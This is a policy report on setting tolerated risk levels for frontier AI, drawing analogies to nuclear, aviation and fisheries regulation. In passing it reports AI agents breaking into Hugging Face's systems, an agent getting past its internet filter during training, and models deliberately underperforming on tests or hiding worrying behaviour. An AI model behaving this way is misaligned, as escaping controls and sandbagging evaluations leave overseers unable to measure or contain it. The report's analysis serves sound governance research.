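Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits on the risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the aviation figure and the British nuclear figures below. The others come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such limits.

| Activity | Harm | Tolerated probability |
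|---|---|---|
| US airliner | Failure that prevents a safe landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plant | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US nuclear reactor | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| European concert hall or grandstand | Structural failure | 1 in 10 million per year |

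Even the low estimate of AI risk is high by these standards. Extinction would kill every member of the public, so a 0.04% yearly chance of it gives each person at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying each year. That is four times the level at which British regulators call the risk from a nuclear plant unacceptable. People whose estimates of the total differ a hundredfold could still agree that it exceeds the British nuclear limit.

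There is good reason not to borrow a limit from the table directly, because each one applies to a single aircraft, plant or building, and the total risk grows with the number of them. Four hundred reactors that each just met the American limit for core damage would together have about a 4% chance of at least one such accident a year. A tolerated total for AI has to cover all developers, so it is closer to a total allowable catch than to a safety standard for one boat.

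The benefits differ too. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases may accept more risk from it than from a power station, which has substitutes. Koessler and colleagues list how to weigh benefits against risk as one of three value judgments behind any tolerance, along with how much to spend on reducing the risk and how to treat uncertainty. They do not propose a number. Under their sample threshold, an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a cyberattack causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

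They also advise against basing any decision on such a threshold alone, because AI risk estimates are too unreliable and companies would have a reason to produce low ones. They suggest that a company set a tolerance, use it to work out which model capabilities would be too dangerous, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* also warns of invented low probabilities, but concludes that developers should keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and well below what engineers accept for a skyscraper.

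Experts also disagree about how to justify a figure. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Most agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They did not agree on whether to base thresholds on cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, public preferences or the practice of other industries.

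### What developers say they tolerate

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other developers all scored below 10%.

None of the twelve developers stated a tolerance as probability times severity. By that measure, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100 million chance of a billion deaths are equal, at ten expected deaths each. A society that especially fears the larger disaster would need a stricter limit for it. The developers mostly described the severity and left out the probability. xAI describes harm of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI describes thousands of deaths or grave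 injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind says it sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Even if each company supplied a probability for disasters under its own definition, the probabilities could not be added up, because a disaster that xAI counts might be too small for OpenAI's definition. Fisheries managers avoid this problem by measuring every user's catch in tonnes.

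There are reasons to treat the low scores with some caution, although the missing probabilities do not depend on how strict the grading was. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped develop the standard they used. They graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do in practice, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

### Triggers, margins and promises to pause

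Frontier AI already has something like the trigger in a harvest control rule. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's members use capability thresholds. A developer tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as helping unskilled people build chemical weapons. If it does, the developer must judge whether the safeguards are good enough before releasing the model or training it further.

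A few thresholds are numerical. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. The required safeguards are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that set a measurable standard for them, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals.

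Unlike a harvest control rule, a capability threshold applies to one company at a time. If five developers cross the same threshold in the same month, each has to improve its own safeguards, but the threshold doesn't limit their combined risk.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, requires signatories to set safety margins that allow for errors in their risk assessments and for safeguards that fail. These margins serve the same purpose as the groundfish buffer, but the Code has no formula for how much they must grow as uncertainty grows. Two developers with the same evidence could choose very different margins and both claim to comply.

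Developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards fall short. The highest mark Stelling and colleagues gave these promises was 50%, which went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical thresholds. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision to the company.

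In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause AI development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause for this reason unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The promise thus still applies when a pause would set the company back least. Fisheries managers have also rewritten rules that began to hurt, but a government usually has to do so openly and for every boat at once.

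### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some training in 2026, after two incidents. In one of them, in July, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

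On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

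OpenAI decided the scope and length of these pauses case by case. A rule agreed in advance would have specified which kinds of incident pause which training, for how long, and who decides that the safeguards are adequate. It would also have applied to OpenAI's competitors, who could otherwise keep training while OpenAI waited.

Deciding case by case has an advantage because a rule can list only the incidents its writers thought of, and few people would have listed an agent consulting another company's chatbot. ICCAT added the exceptional-circumstances protocol to its bluefin rule for the same reason. OpenAI's response was faster and harsher than that protocol's default cut of 10%. But OpenAI both decided on the pause and lost money from it, so a milder incident, or one in a more competitive month, might have led to a shorter pause or none.

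### Arrangements on pacing since October 2026

Many employees of frontier AI companies want a way for the companies to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build these tools.

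The arrangements made since then mostly concern individual companies. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 3 December the government and the signatories set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Auditors could eventually serve as something like the observers on fishing boats, but these milestones do not include a limit on risk for them to check.

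Anthropic announced on 30 November that it, too, would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It moved the start for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment with its intended behavior. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making the next one more capable.

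Amodei wants the law to make every developer near the frontier wait 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators extend the wait. This would limit how fast AI systems could improve their own successors. Even if training took no time, a developer could complete only four to six rounds of this improvement a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. The wait resembles a closed season in fishing, which slows each boat down but does not limit how much it catches when it is out, or how many boats there are. Amodei's other proposals come closer to a limit, since they would let the authorities stop the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, though someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

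Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that a voluntary delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day that training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection is fair as far as verification goes, since inspectors can weigh a catch on the quay but have no equivalent check yet for a training run that has not happened.

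OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, supports limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Such limits would apply to what AI can do, so developers would still need to judge separately how much risk comes with a given level of capability.

### Marginal risk

Many developers measure a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If free software already helps criminals write computer viruses, a new model that helps them no more than that software does has a marginal risk near zero, however dangerous viruses are.

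The choice of baseline matters because some baselines rise as developers release more capable models. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared the dangers of an unprotected model with a fixed baseline from 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used a rising baseline, the tools available at the time, which for Meta included other companies' frontier models.

The main objection to limiting only the risk that each release adds is that the total can grow without anyone breaking a rule, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose no release may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe, and five developers each release four models a year that add 0.08 points each. Every release is within the limit, but the total rises by 1.6 points a year. If the limit instead applied to everything a developer had added since a fixed date, the five together could add no more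 than 0.5 points. Canada's lower limit for northern cod raised a similar concern.

Marginal risks also do not add up to the total when the risks are large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 94%, compared with 84% for two developers, so each developer adds about 10 points. These contributions sum to 29 points, leaving 65 that no developer accounts for. Fish catches do add up to the total catch. If each developer's chance were 1%, the gap would almost disappear, so the shares could be added safely for a small tolerated total but not for a large actual one.

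Defenders of marginal risk reply that a fixed baseline can penalize careful developers without protecting anyone. If a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, holding back a safer one may prevent very little harm, and it gives the rival more customers. Krill skippers at the Antarctic Peninsula faced the same choice between holding back and competing with rivals.

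Some developers have put conditions on the argument. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change publicly, and stayed more protective than the competitor. Anthropic likewise promised to remain more cautious than the competitor. These conditions slow the decline in standards, but two companies can each stay slightly stricter than the least careful developer and still end up with much weaker safeguards than they started with.

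The reply is reasonable for a single company with no influence over its rivals, but it is a poor basis for regulation, because a regulator can restrain all the companies and so has to consider their combined risk. The Frontier Model Forum itself considers the question of baselines open and thinks common practices across the industry would help.

### A cap with tradable permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap-and-trade system for computing power, or compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and how much compute developers may use for them in a given period. Developers would need permits, which they could buy from one another.

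The number of permits a developer needs would depend partly on a risk multiplier set after independent evaluations. In an invented example, the regulator issues 1,000 permits. A training run of 200 units needs 100 permits if the developer has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, but 400 if it has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2. Developers would save money by making their models safer.

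Because of the multiplier, the cap also does not fix the total amount of compute. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, together they could use 2,000 units. That is fine if their safeguards really halve the risk. But if evaluators overrate everyone's safeguards in the same way, the actual total risk rises even though each developer stays within its permits, much as every Canadian boat could keep to its quota while the northern cod stock collapsed.

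Compute is an attractive unit for a cap because suppliers already meter and bill it. But it measures effort, as hours at sea do in fishing. Better sonar let fishers catch more per hour, and developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. A constant cap would therefore allow more capable models every year. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

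Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm. He also expects disputes over which runs count as high-stakes and efforts to split large runs into pieces below the threshold. He notes that European regulators issued too many carbon permits at first and later tightened the cap. Because his permits would cover a set period, a regulator could issue fewer in the next period without buying any back, which New Zealand could not do under its fixed tonnages.

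He does not say how large the cap should be. To set it, a regulator would have to decide how much total risk to tolerate and then estimate how much risk a unit of compute creates. That estimate would be at least as uncertain as the surveys.

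## A catch-limit rule applied to an AI risk total

This section applies a catch-limit rule to frontier AI to see which parts would work. The scheme is this report's own, and any numbers without a cited source are invented.

### What stands for the fish and the catch

A fisheries manager needs three things that each have a counterpart in AI: a catch that inspectors can weigh, an estimate of the stock, and a decision about how much risk to accept.

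| In a fishery | For frontier AI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes caught | Number of frontier models released | Counting |
| Estimated stock | Estimated risk of catastrophe per release | Models and expert judgment |
| Accepted risk | Tolerated total | Political decision |

A frontier release here means that a developer makes one of the most capable models of its time available to outside users. The basic rule is a division:

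releases allowed = tolerated total / risk per release

Underestimating the AI risk is equivalent to overestimating the northern cod stock. A catch limit rises with the estimate of the stock, while the number of releases allowed falls as the estimate of the risk rises.

Developers' own policies would not supply the tolerated total. None gives it as a probability, and Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's definition of unacceptable harm covers misuse but not loss of human control over AI.

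The division also assumes that the risk of each release is small and that the risks add up. If the risks are independent, ten releases that each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe together carry a chance of very nearly 1 in 10,000. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually monitoring an AI system's risk, uses a similar sum within a single system, where separate budgets for data, hardware and models add up to the total.

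Real releases may interact. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns that several models, each below a company's threshold for catastrophic risk, could together exceed it, for instance if attackers combine them. The true total would then be higher than the sum of the models' separate risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) says that a trick for getting past one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has reviewed it. That would not necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it could make many of them happen at once.

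Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that AI developers' policies tend to judge each risk separately and often include no method for combining them.

### Ten releases a year, or none

Suppose governments tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, which adds up to about 1% over a century. The median risk estimate is 1 in 100,000 per release, so without a buffer the limit is ten releases a year.

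The groundfish formula multiplies this limit by exp(sigma × z), where z depends on P*, the probability that the allowed releases carry more risk than governments tolerate. For simplicity, we assume that any error in the estimate is the same for every release, so if experts have understated the risk of one release, they have understated the risk of all of them.

The table uses two values of sigma. The first, 0.36, is what Ralston and colleagues measured for Pacific fish. The second, 2.3, makes one standard deviation a factor of ten, so the true risk has about a two in three chance of being between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. This is not an extreme assumption, since multiplying five uncertain steps toward an attack gave a sigma of about 2.5 in the previous section.

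| How the regulator sets the limit | Sigma 0.36 | Sigma 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer (P* = 0.50) | 10 | 10 |
| P* = 0.40 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| P* = 0.05 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected risk no higher than the tolerated total | 9.4 | 0.7 |

If experts knew the risk of a release as well as scientists know those fish stocks, a strict P* of 0.05 would still allow five releases. With tenfold uncertainty, it would allow 0.2, which means none. A regulator who wanted to keep the industry going might therefore choose a P* of 0.40, as the Pacific council did for most of its less-studied stocks, and allow 5.6 releases.

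The strict limit with good data allows 5.5 releases and the lenient limit with poor data allows 5.6, but the average risk is about 60% of the tolerated total under the first and almost eight times that total under the second.

### Expected risk

The difference arises because P* does not limit how far the total can exceed the tolerance. The alternative in the last row of the table limits the expected risk, which is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

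Suppose there is a 90% chance that a release carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. The median risk is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 9,000. The average is the overall chance of catastrophe, given what people know. The harm to victims is the same whether a safe technology failed through bad luck or people misjudged a dangerous one.

When the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is

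median × exp(sigma² / 2)

The average is only 7% above the median with a sigma of 0.36, but 14 times the median with a sigma of 2.3, or about 1 in 7,000 per release. At that higher average, one release would exceed the tolerance for the whole year, so the formula allows 0.7 releases for the year.

A P* of 0.40 keeps the expected risk within the tolerance only if sigma is below about 0.5, the value the Pacific council now uses for its best-studied stocks. With a sigma of 2.3, the regulator would have to lower P* to about 0.12, so a P* that is reasonable for fish can be far too high for AI even if governments are equally cautious about both.

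There are precedents for judging by expected risk. Travers (1999), then head of operations at the US nuclear regulator, explains in the memo *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the agency had set its goals for deaths from reactor accidents in terms of the mean of the probability distribution. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that anyone who needs a single figure for earthquake hazard should always use the mean rather than a percentile. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) base their thresholds for AI misuse on expected harm, which they calculate as the number of attacks a year times the chance of success times the harm from each success.

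The main objection is that the average depends heavily on the possibilities people know least about. With a sigma of 2.3, half of the expected risk comes from the 1% chance that a release is more than 200 times as dangerous as the median estimate. No data show the shape of the curve that far out. The median barely depends on that part of the curve, which makes P* look more scientific. But ignoring the worst 1% amounts to assuming that it adds no risk, and no evidence supports that either.

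Staff at the US nuclear regulator proposed treating its numerical safety objectives as "aiming points" and not as a substitute for existing regulations, because the uncertainties were still sizeable (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The agency also left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring that risk. An AI regulator could hardly leave out deliberate misuse, because it is a large part of what developers test for.

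Measuring expected harm in dollars can also obscure the difference between frequent crime and rare catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion of expected cyber harm a year. About 73% of that harm would come from phishing, common malware and similar crimes. A regulator concerned with catastrophe would have to count the remaining risks separately.

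### When experts dispute the median

A buffer can allow for error around an estimate that people accept, but not for a dispute about the estimate itself. Suppose optimists put the median risk at 1 in 100,000 per release and pessimists put it at 1 in 1,000, and each group is fairly sure of its figure, with a sigma of 0.36. At a P* of 0.40, the optimists would allow nine releases a year, while the pessimists would allow 0.09, or one every eleven years.

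The regulator could combine the two views by giving each a weight. With a P* of 0.40, the limit is zero releases if the optimists' view gets 59% of the weight, and four if it gets 61%. The limit jumps because it depends on whether the pessimists' weight is above or below 40%, and hardly at all on how dangerous the pessimists think AI is. If they raised their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the limit at 61% would still be four.

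A limit on expected risk avoids the jump, but it gives the pessimists far more influence. The limit allows one release a year only if their view has no more than about 8% of the weight. If they raised their estimate to 1 in 100, that maximum weight would fall below 1%. People who wanted to stop all releases would have a reason to exaggerate the risk, just as developers have a reason to understate it.

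The estimates in the previous section differ about as much. If developers made 20 releases a year, the 0.04% annual risk of extinction would mean a risk of 1 in 50,000 per release, and the tolerance would allow five releases a year. The 4.7% risk of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would mean about 1 in 430 per release, and the tolerance would allow 0.04 releases a year. Because the two figures concern different outcomes, governments would have to agree on what counts as a catastrophe before they could argue about weights.

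### Dividing the releases

If governments agreed on a limit, they could divide it in percentages, as New Zealand does with its catch limits. Under a limit of ten releases, three developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would get five, three and two. If a new estimate cut the limit to five, they would get 2.5, 1.5 and one.

Developers can't make half a release, so they would need to trade fractions of a release or save them for later. Norway lets its whalers carry unused quota forward, but developers could use too many saved releases in the same year and exceed that year's tolerance. The regulator would have to limit how many releases developers could save.

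Percentage shares would require developers to register every release and to stop releasing models once they had used up their share. The regulator would need the legal power to block a release, a rule for newcomers, and a set-aside for models from companies or countries outside the scheme. It would also have to verify the risk estimates, because a developer with half the releases gains most from a low estimate.

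Counting each release equally gives a developer no credit for making its models safer. The regulator could instead divide the tolerated total risk among developers, rather than a number of releases. A developer with a 50% share could then add up to 5 in 100,000 of risk a year, which is enough for five releases at the median risk or ten at half that risk.

This rewards safety, but it also rewards a developer for claiming that a dangerous model is safe. Kasirzadeh suggests tying developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models. That could work for errors that outsiders discover, but a fine is of little use if the first sign of the error is a catastrophe.

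### Old evidence, deadlock and surprises

The whale procedure lowers the catch limit when no new survey arrives. An AI version might cut the limit by 20% for every six months without a new independent assessment. A limit of ten releases a year would then fall to 8 after six months, 6.4 after a year, and 4.1 after two years. AI models change much faster than whale stocks, so evidence about them goes out of date faster. Mehta, who adapts bank capital rules to the AI that companies use internally, suggests reference periods of weeks to a few quarters.

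Mehta also wants stricter controls on models that have had little testing. Mehta measures testing by the hours experts have spent attacking a model, weighted by their independence and access. With the current placeholder weights, an hour with access to the model's internals counts in full, and an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2. Mehta acknowledges that a heavily tested model is not always safer, and would discount hours spent repeating what others have already tried.

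For the limit to depend on fresh evidence in this way, developers would have to let outsiders examine their models in depth. The regulator would have to decide what counts as a new assessment and have enough assessors to do the work. If it had too few, the limit would fall because of a backlog, and developers could reasonably complain.

While experts disagree, governments could provisionally cap releases at, for example, the previous year's number. CCAMLR's provisional krill limit leaves a wide margin for survey error, but an AI cap based on current practice would have no such margin. By the pessimists' estimate, ten releases a year carry 100 times the tolerated total risk. The cap would stop the number of releases from growing, but each release could still be more dangerous than the last.

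Developers would have to accept this cap before anyone had proved that more releases were dangerous. The regulator would need to agree in advance what happens if the dispute continues. The cap could fall each year until governments agreed on a better one, to avoid a deadlock like the one over krill.

A suspension clause, like the bluefin protocol, would list findings that stop releases until the regulator has reviewed them. The list could include a serious incident, a missing report or an unexpected test result. Anterola and colleagues propose a similar trigger for cyberattacks, but it calls for stronger safeguards rather than a halt. Their trigger uses a simulated corporate network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, within a fixed computing budget.

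No model completed all 32 steps before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI's policy had a cyber threshold, and the company introduced new safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered no protocol under it. A common rule would have applied to both companies.

The proposed trigger needs some changes. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't activate the trigger. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still be enough. Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a weaker ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts in about 60% of tests. The regulator should specify both the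 number of attempts and the number of successes needed to activate the trigger.

Developers would have to report bad news promptly, and the regulator would need the power to demand it. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber trigger "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". California's law on frontier AI, for example, penalizes a developer for breaking its own safety policy, but not for failing to meet a common standard. According to Mehta, neither of the two US agencies best placed to receive incident reports has a mandate to require them.

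### Whether a regulator can measure use

Catch limits depend on inspectors being able to measure the catch. A regulator could count model releases more easily than fish, but releases are less interchangeable than tonnes of cod. Two releases of the same model can differ greatly in risk, depending on whether the company lets anyone download it, offers it through a monitored service or restricts it to customers whose identity it has checked.

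Anterola and colleagues calculate that, for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, these conditions would need to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access to keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year. One public release would then count as much as nearly 70 restricted ones. But the researchers supplied many of the calculation's inputs themselves, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, not as something any company has achieved.

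A count of releases also misses models that companies use only internally. Mehta points out that companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and that their own staff have the most capable versions. Ziosi and colleagues say that outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

The regulator can choose a better unit by registering large training runs and internal uses as well as releases, and by giving each type of access its own weight. The weights would be rough at first, but companies already keep records of who uses their models and how. Of the conditions for a catch-limit rule, this is probably the easiest to meet.

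### Whether independent surveys exist

Research ships survey fish without the fishing companies' permission, whereas outside assessors of AI usually depend on the developer for access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results. The companies that signed the White House accord are also to hire their own auditors.

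The tests err toward understating a model's abilities. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that an evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. They believe that superintelligence would most likely lead to disaster, but this point does not depend on that belief. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately do worse when they recognize a test. A model that hides an ability looks safer, which raises the limit on releases, whereas fish that avoid the survey net make the stock look smaller, which lowers the catch limit.

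The simulated corporate network comes closest to a repeated survey. The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 22 for the two models of April 2026. Part of that rise may come from the test, just as a survey ship's catch can rise because it has a better net. The first model had only a tenth of the computing budget, and a tenfold increase has improved results on this network by up to 59%.

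A public body could fix the budget, run the same test on every new model and publish the results. Ziosi and colleagues list other proposals for making assessors independent, including shared funding, lists of auditors that a regulator assigns in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. These reforms would produce reliable measurements of models' abilities over time, but the regulator would still have to convert a result such as 22 steps on a simulated network into a probability of catastrophe.

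### Whether errors show before they are fatal

Three years before the northern cod fishery closed, Canadian scientists discovered that they had overestimated the stock. With AI, the first clear proof that a risk estimate was too low could be a catastrophe, and several years without one would not show that the estimate was right.

Investigating near misses is the best answer to this problem. Collman and colleagues describe how petroleum companies investigate accidents and near misses to find dangers they had not expected. Managers must then either reduce each danger or formally accept it. AI companies also have incidents they could investigate this way, including the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

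People could settle the dispute quickly by counting near misses if they agreed on how to interpret them. Suppose one catastrophe occurs for every 1,000 near misses of a certain kind. With ten releases a year, the optimists' estimate implies one near miss in ten years, and the pessimists' implies ten a year. One year of complete reports would almost certainly show which estimate was closer.

But the ratio of 1,000 is a guess. If ten near misses were recorded in a year, the optimists could keep their estimate by arguing that the ratio is 100,000, since the safeguards had stopped all ten. If none were recorded, the pessimists could argue that people had failed to notice them. They would have some evidence, because Collman and colleagues report that researchers who found worrying behavior in a model sometimes also found that the model had tried to hide it. Recorded near misses could then fall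 as models became more dangerous, much as trawlers' catch rates stayed high while the cod declined.

The reports are also incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues note that reporting to the main public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, is voluntary. A legal duty to report would fix much of this, and Anterola and colleagues expect reports under European and Californian law to improve their estimates. Regulators will probably learn the most from near misses when a danger often occurs in mild forms, such as agents breaking out of a test. They may learn much less about an engineered pandemic, which could have no mild version.

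### Whether the damage can heal

The Pacific council can accept a high chance of overfishing partly because an overfished stock can often recover. Humanity could not recover from extinction, and if millions of people died, pausing AI releases for a few years would not bring them back.

A yearly tolerance also assumes that each year starts fresh, as a fishing season does when the stock has replaced what the boats took. But a model released in January may still be in use several years later. If the 1 in 100,000 is each model's risk for every year it is in use, ten releases in the first year use up the tolerance for as long as all ten stay in use. Governments could allow an eleventh only when a developer withdrew one of the ten. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have downloaded.

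Supporters of continued releases can reply that the risk from an old model may shrink as society's defenses improve, since the same models that help attackers find weaknesses in software help its owners repair them. Anterola and colleagues left defense out of their main estimate and then tested how much it could matter. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from common cybercrime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, the remaining $18.25 billion would come from more sophisticated attacks.

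Under these assumed percentages, improving defenses could make room for some further releases. A regulator should wait for evidence of that improvement before allowing them. Computer owners can install a software patch within days, but defenses against a new disease take much longer to build.

### Whether anyone can simulate it

Scientists could test the whale rule on simulated stocks because they knew what could happen to a whale population. It could grow, shrink, move or die out. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of frontier AI cannot list the possible catastrophes. Without a list, they have nothing to assign probabilities to.

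Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage, adding the chances for alternative routes where an attacker has more than one. They found too little evidence to calculate a threshold. Most existing tests measure how much an AI model helps with information, and there are no generally accepted tests of AI's help with the later stages, where the consequences could be greatest.

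Carpenter and colleagues propose to extend the list through repeated exercises in which one group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The US government has asked insurers to do something similar for terrorism by estimating their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Each round adds events that nobody had considered before. In a simplified mathematical model, the exercises produce better risk estimates than past events alone, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that they can't remove the deeper uncertainty.

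A longer list of catastrophes would let a regulator test a release rule on many possible worlds, as whale scientists tested their catch rule. The whale rule can work for both slow-breeding and fast-breeding stocks because it adjusts the catch limit as new surveys arrive during the simulated century. A release rule would need a similar signal, one that differs between the world optimists expect and the world pessimists expect before a catastrophe happens. Near misses could provide it, but the designers would have to assume a ratio of near misses to catastrophes in the simulation, and optimists and pessimists disagree about that ratio.

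Starting with a small number of releases and watching what happens would not avoid the problem. A small trial catch does little harm to a whale stock, even if scientists have badly overestimated its size. But if the pessimists are right about AI, a single trial release would use up ten years of the tolerated total.
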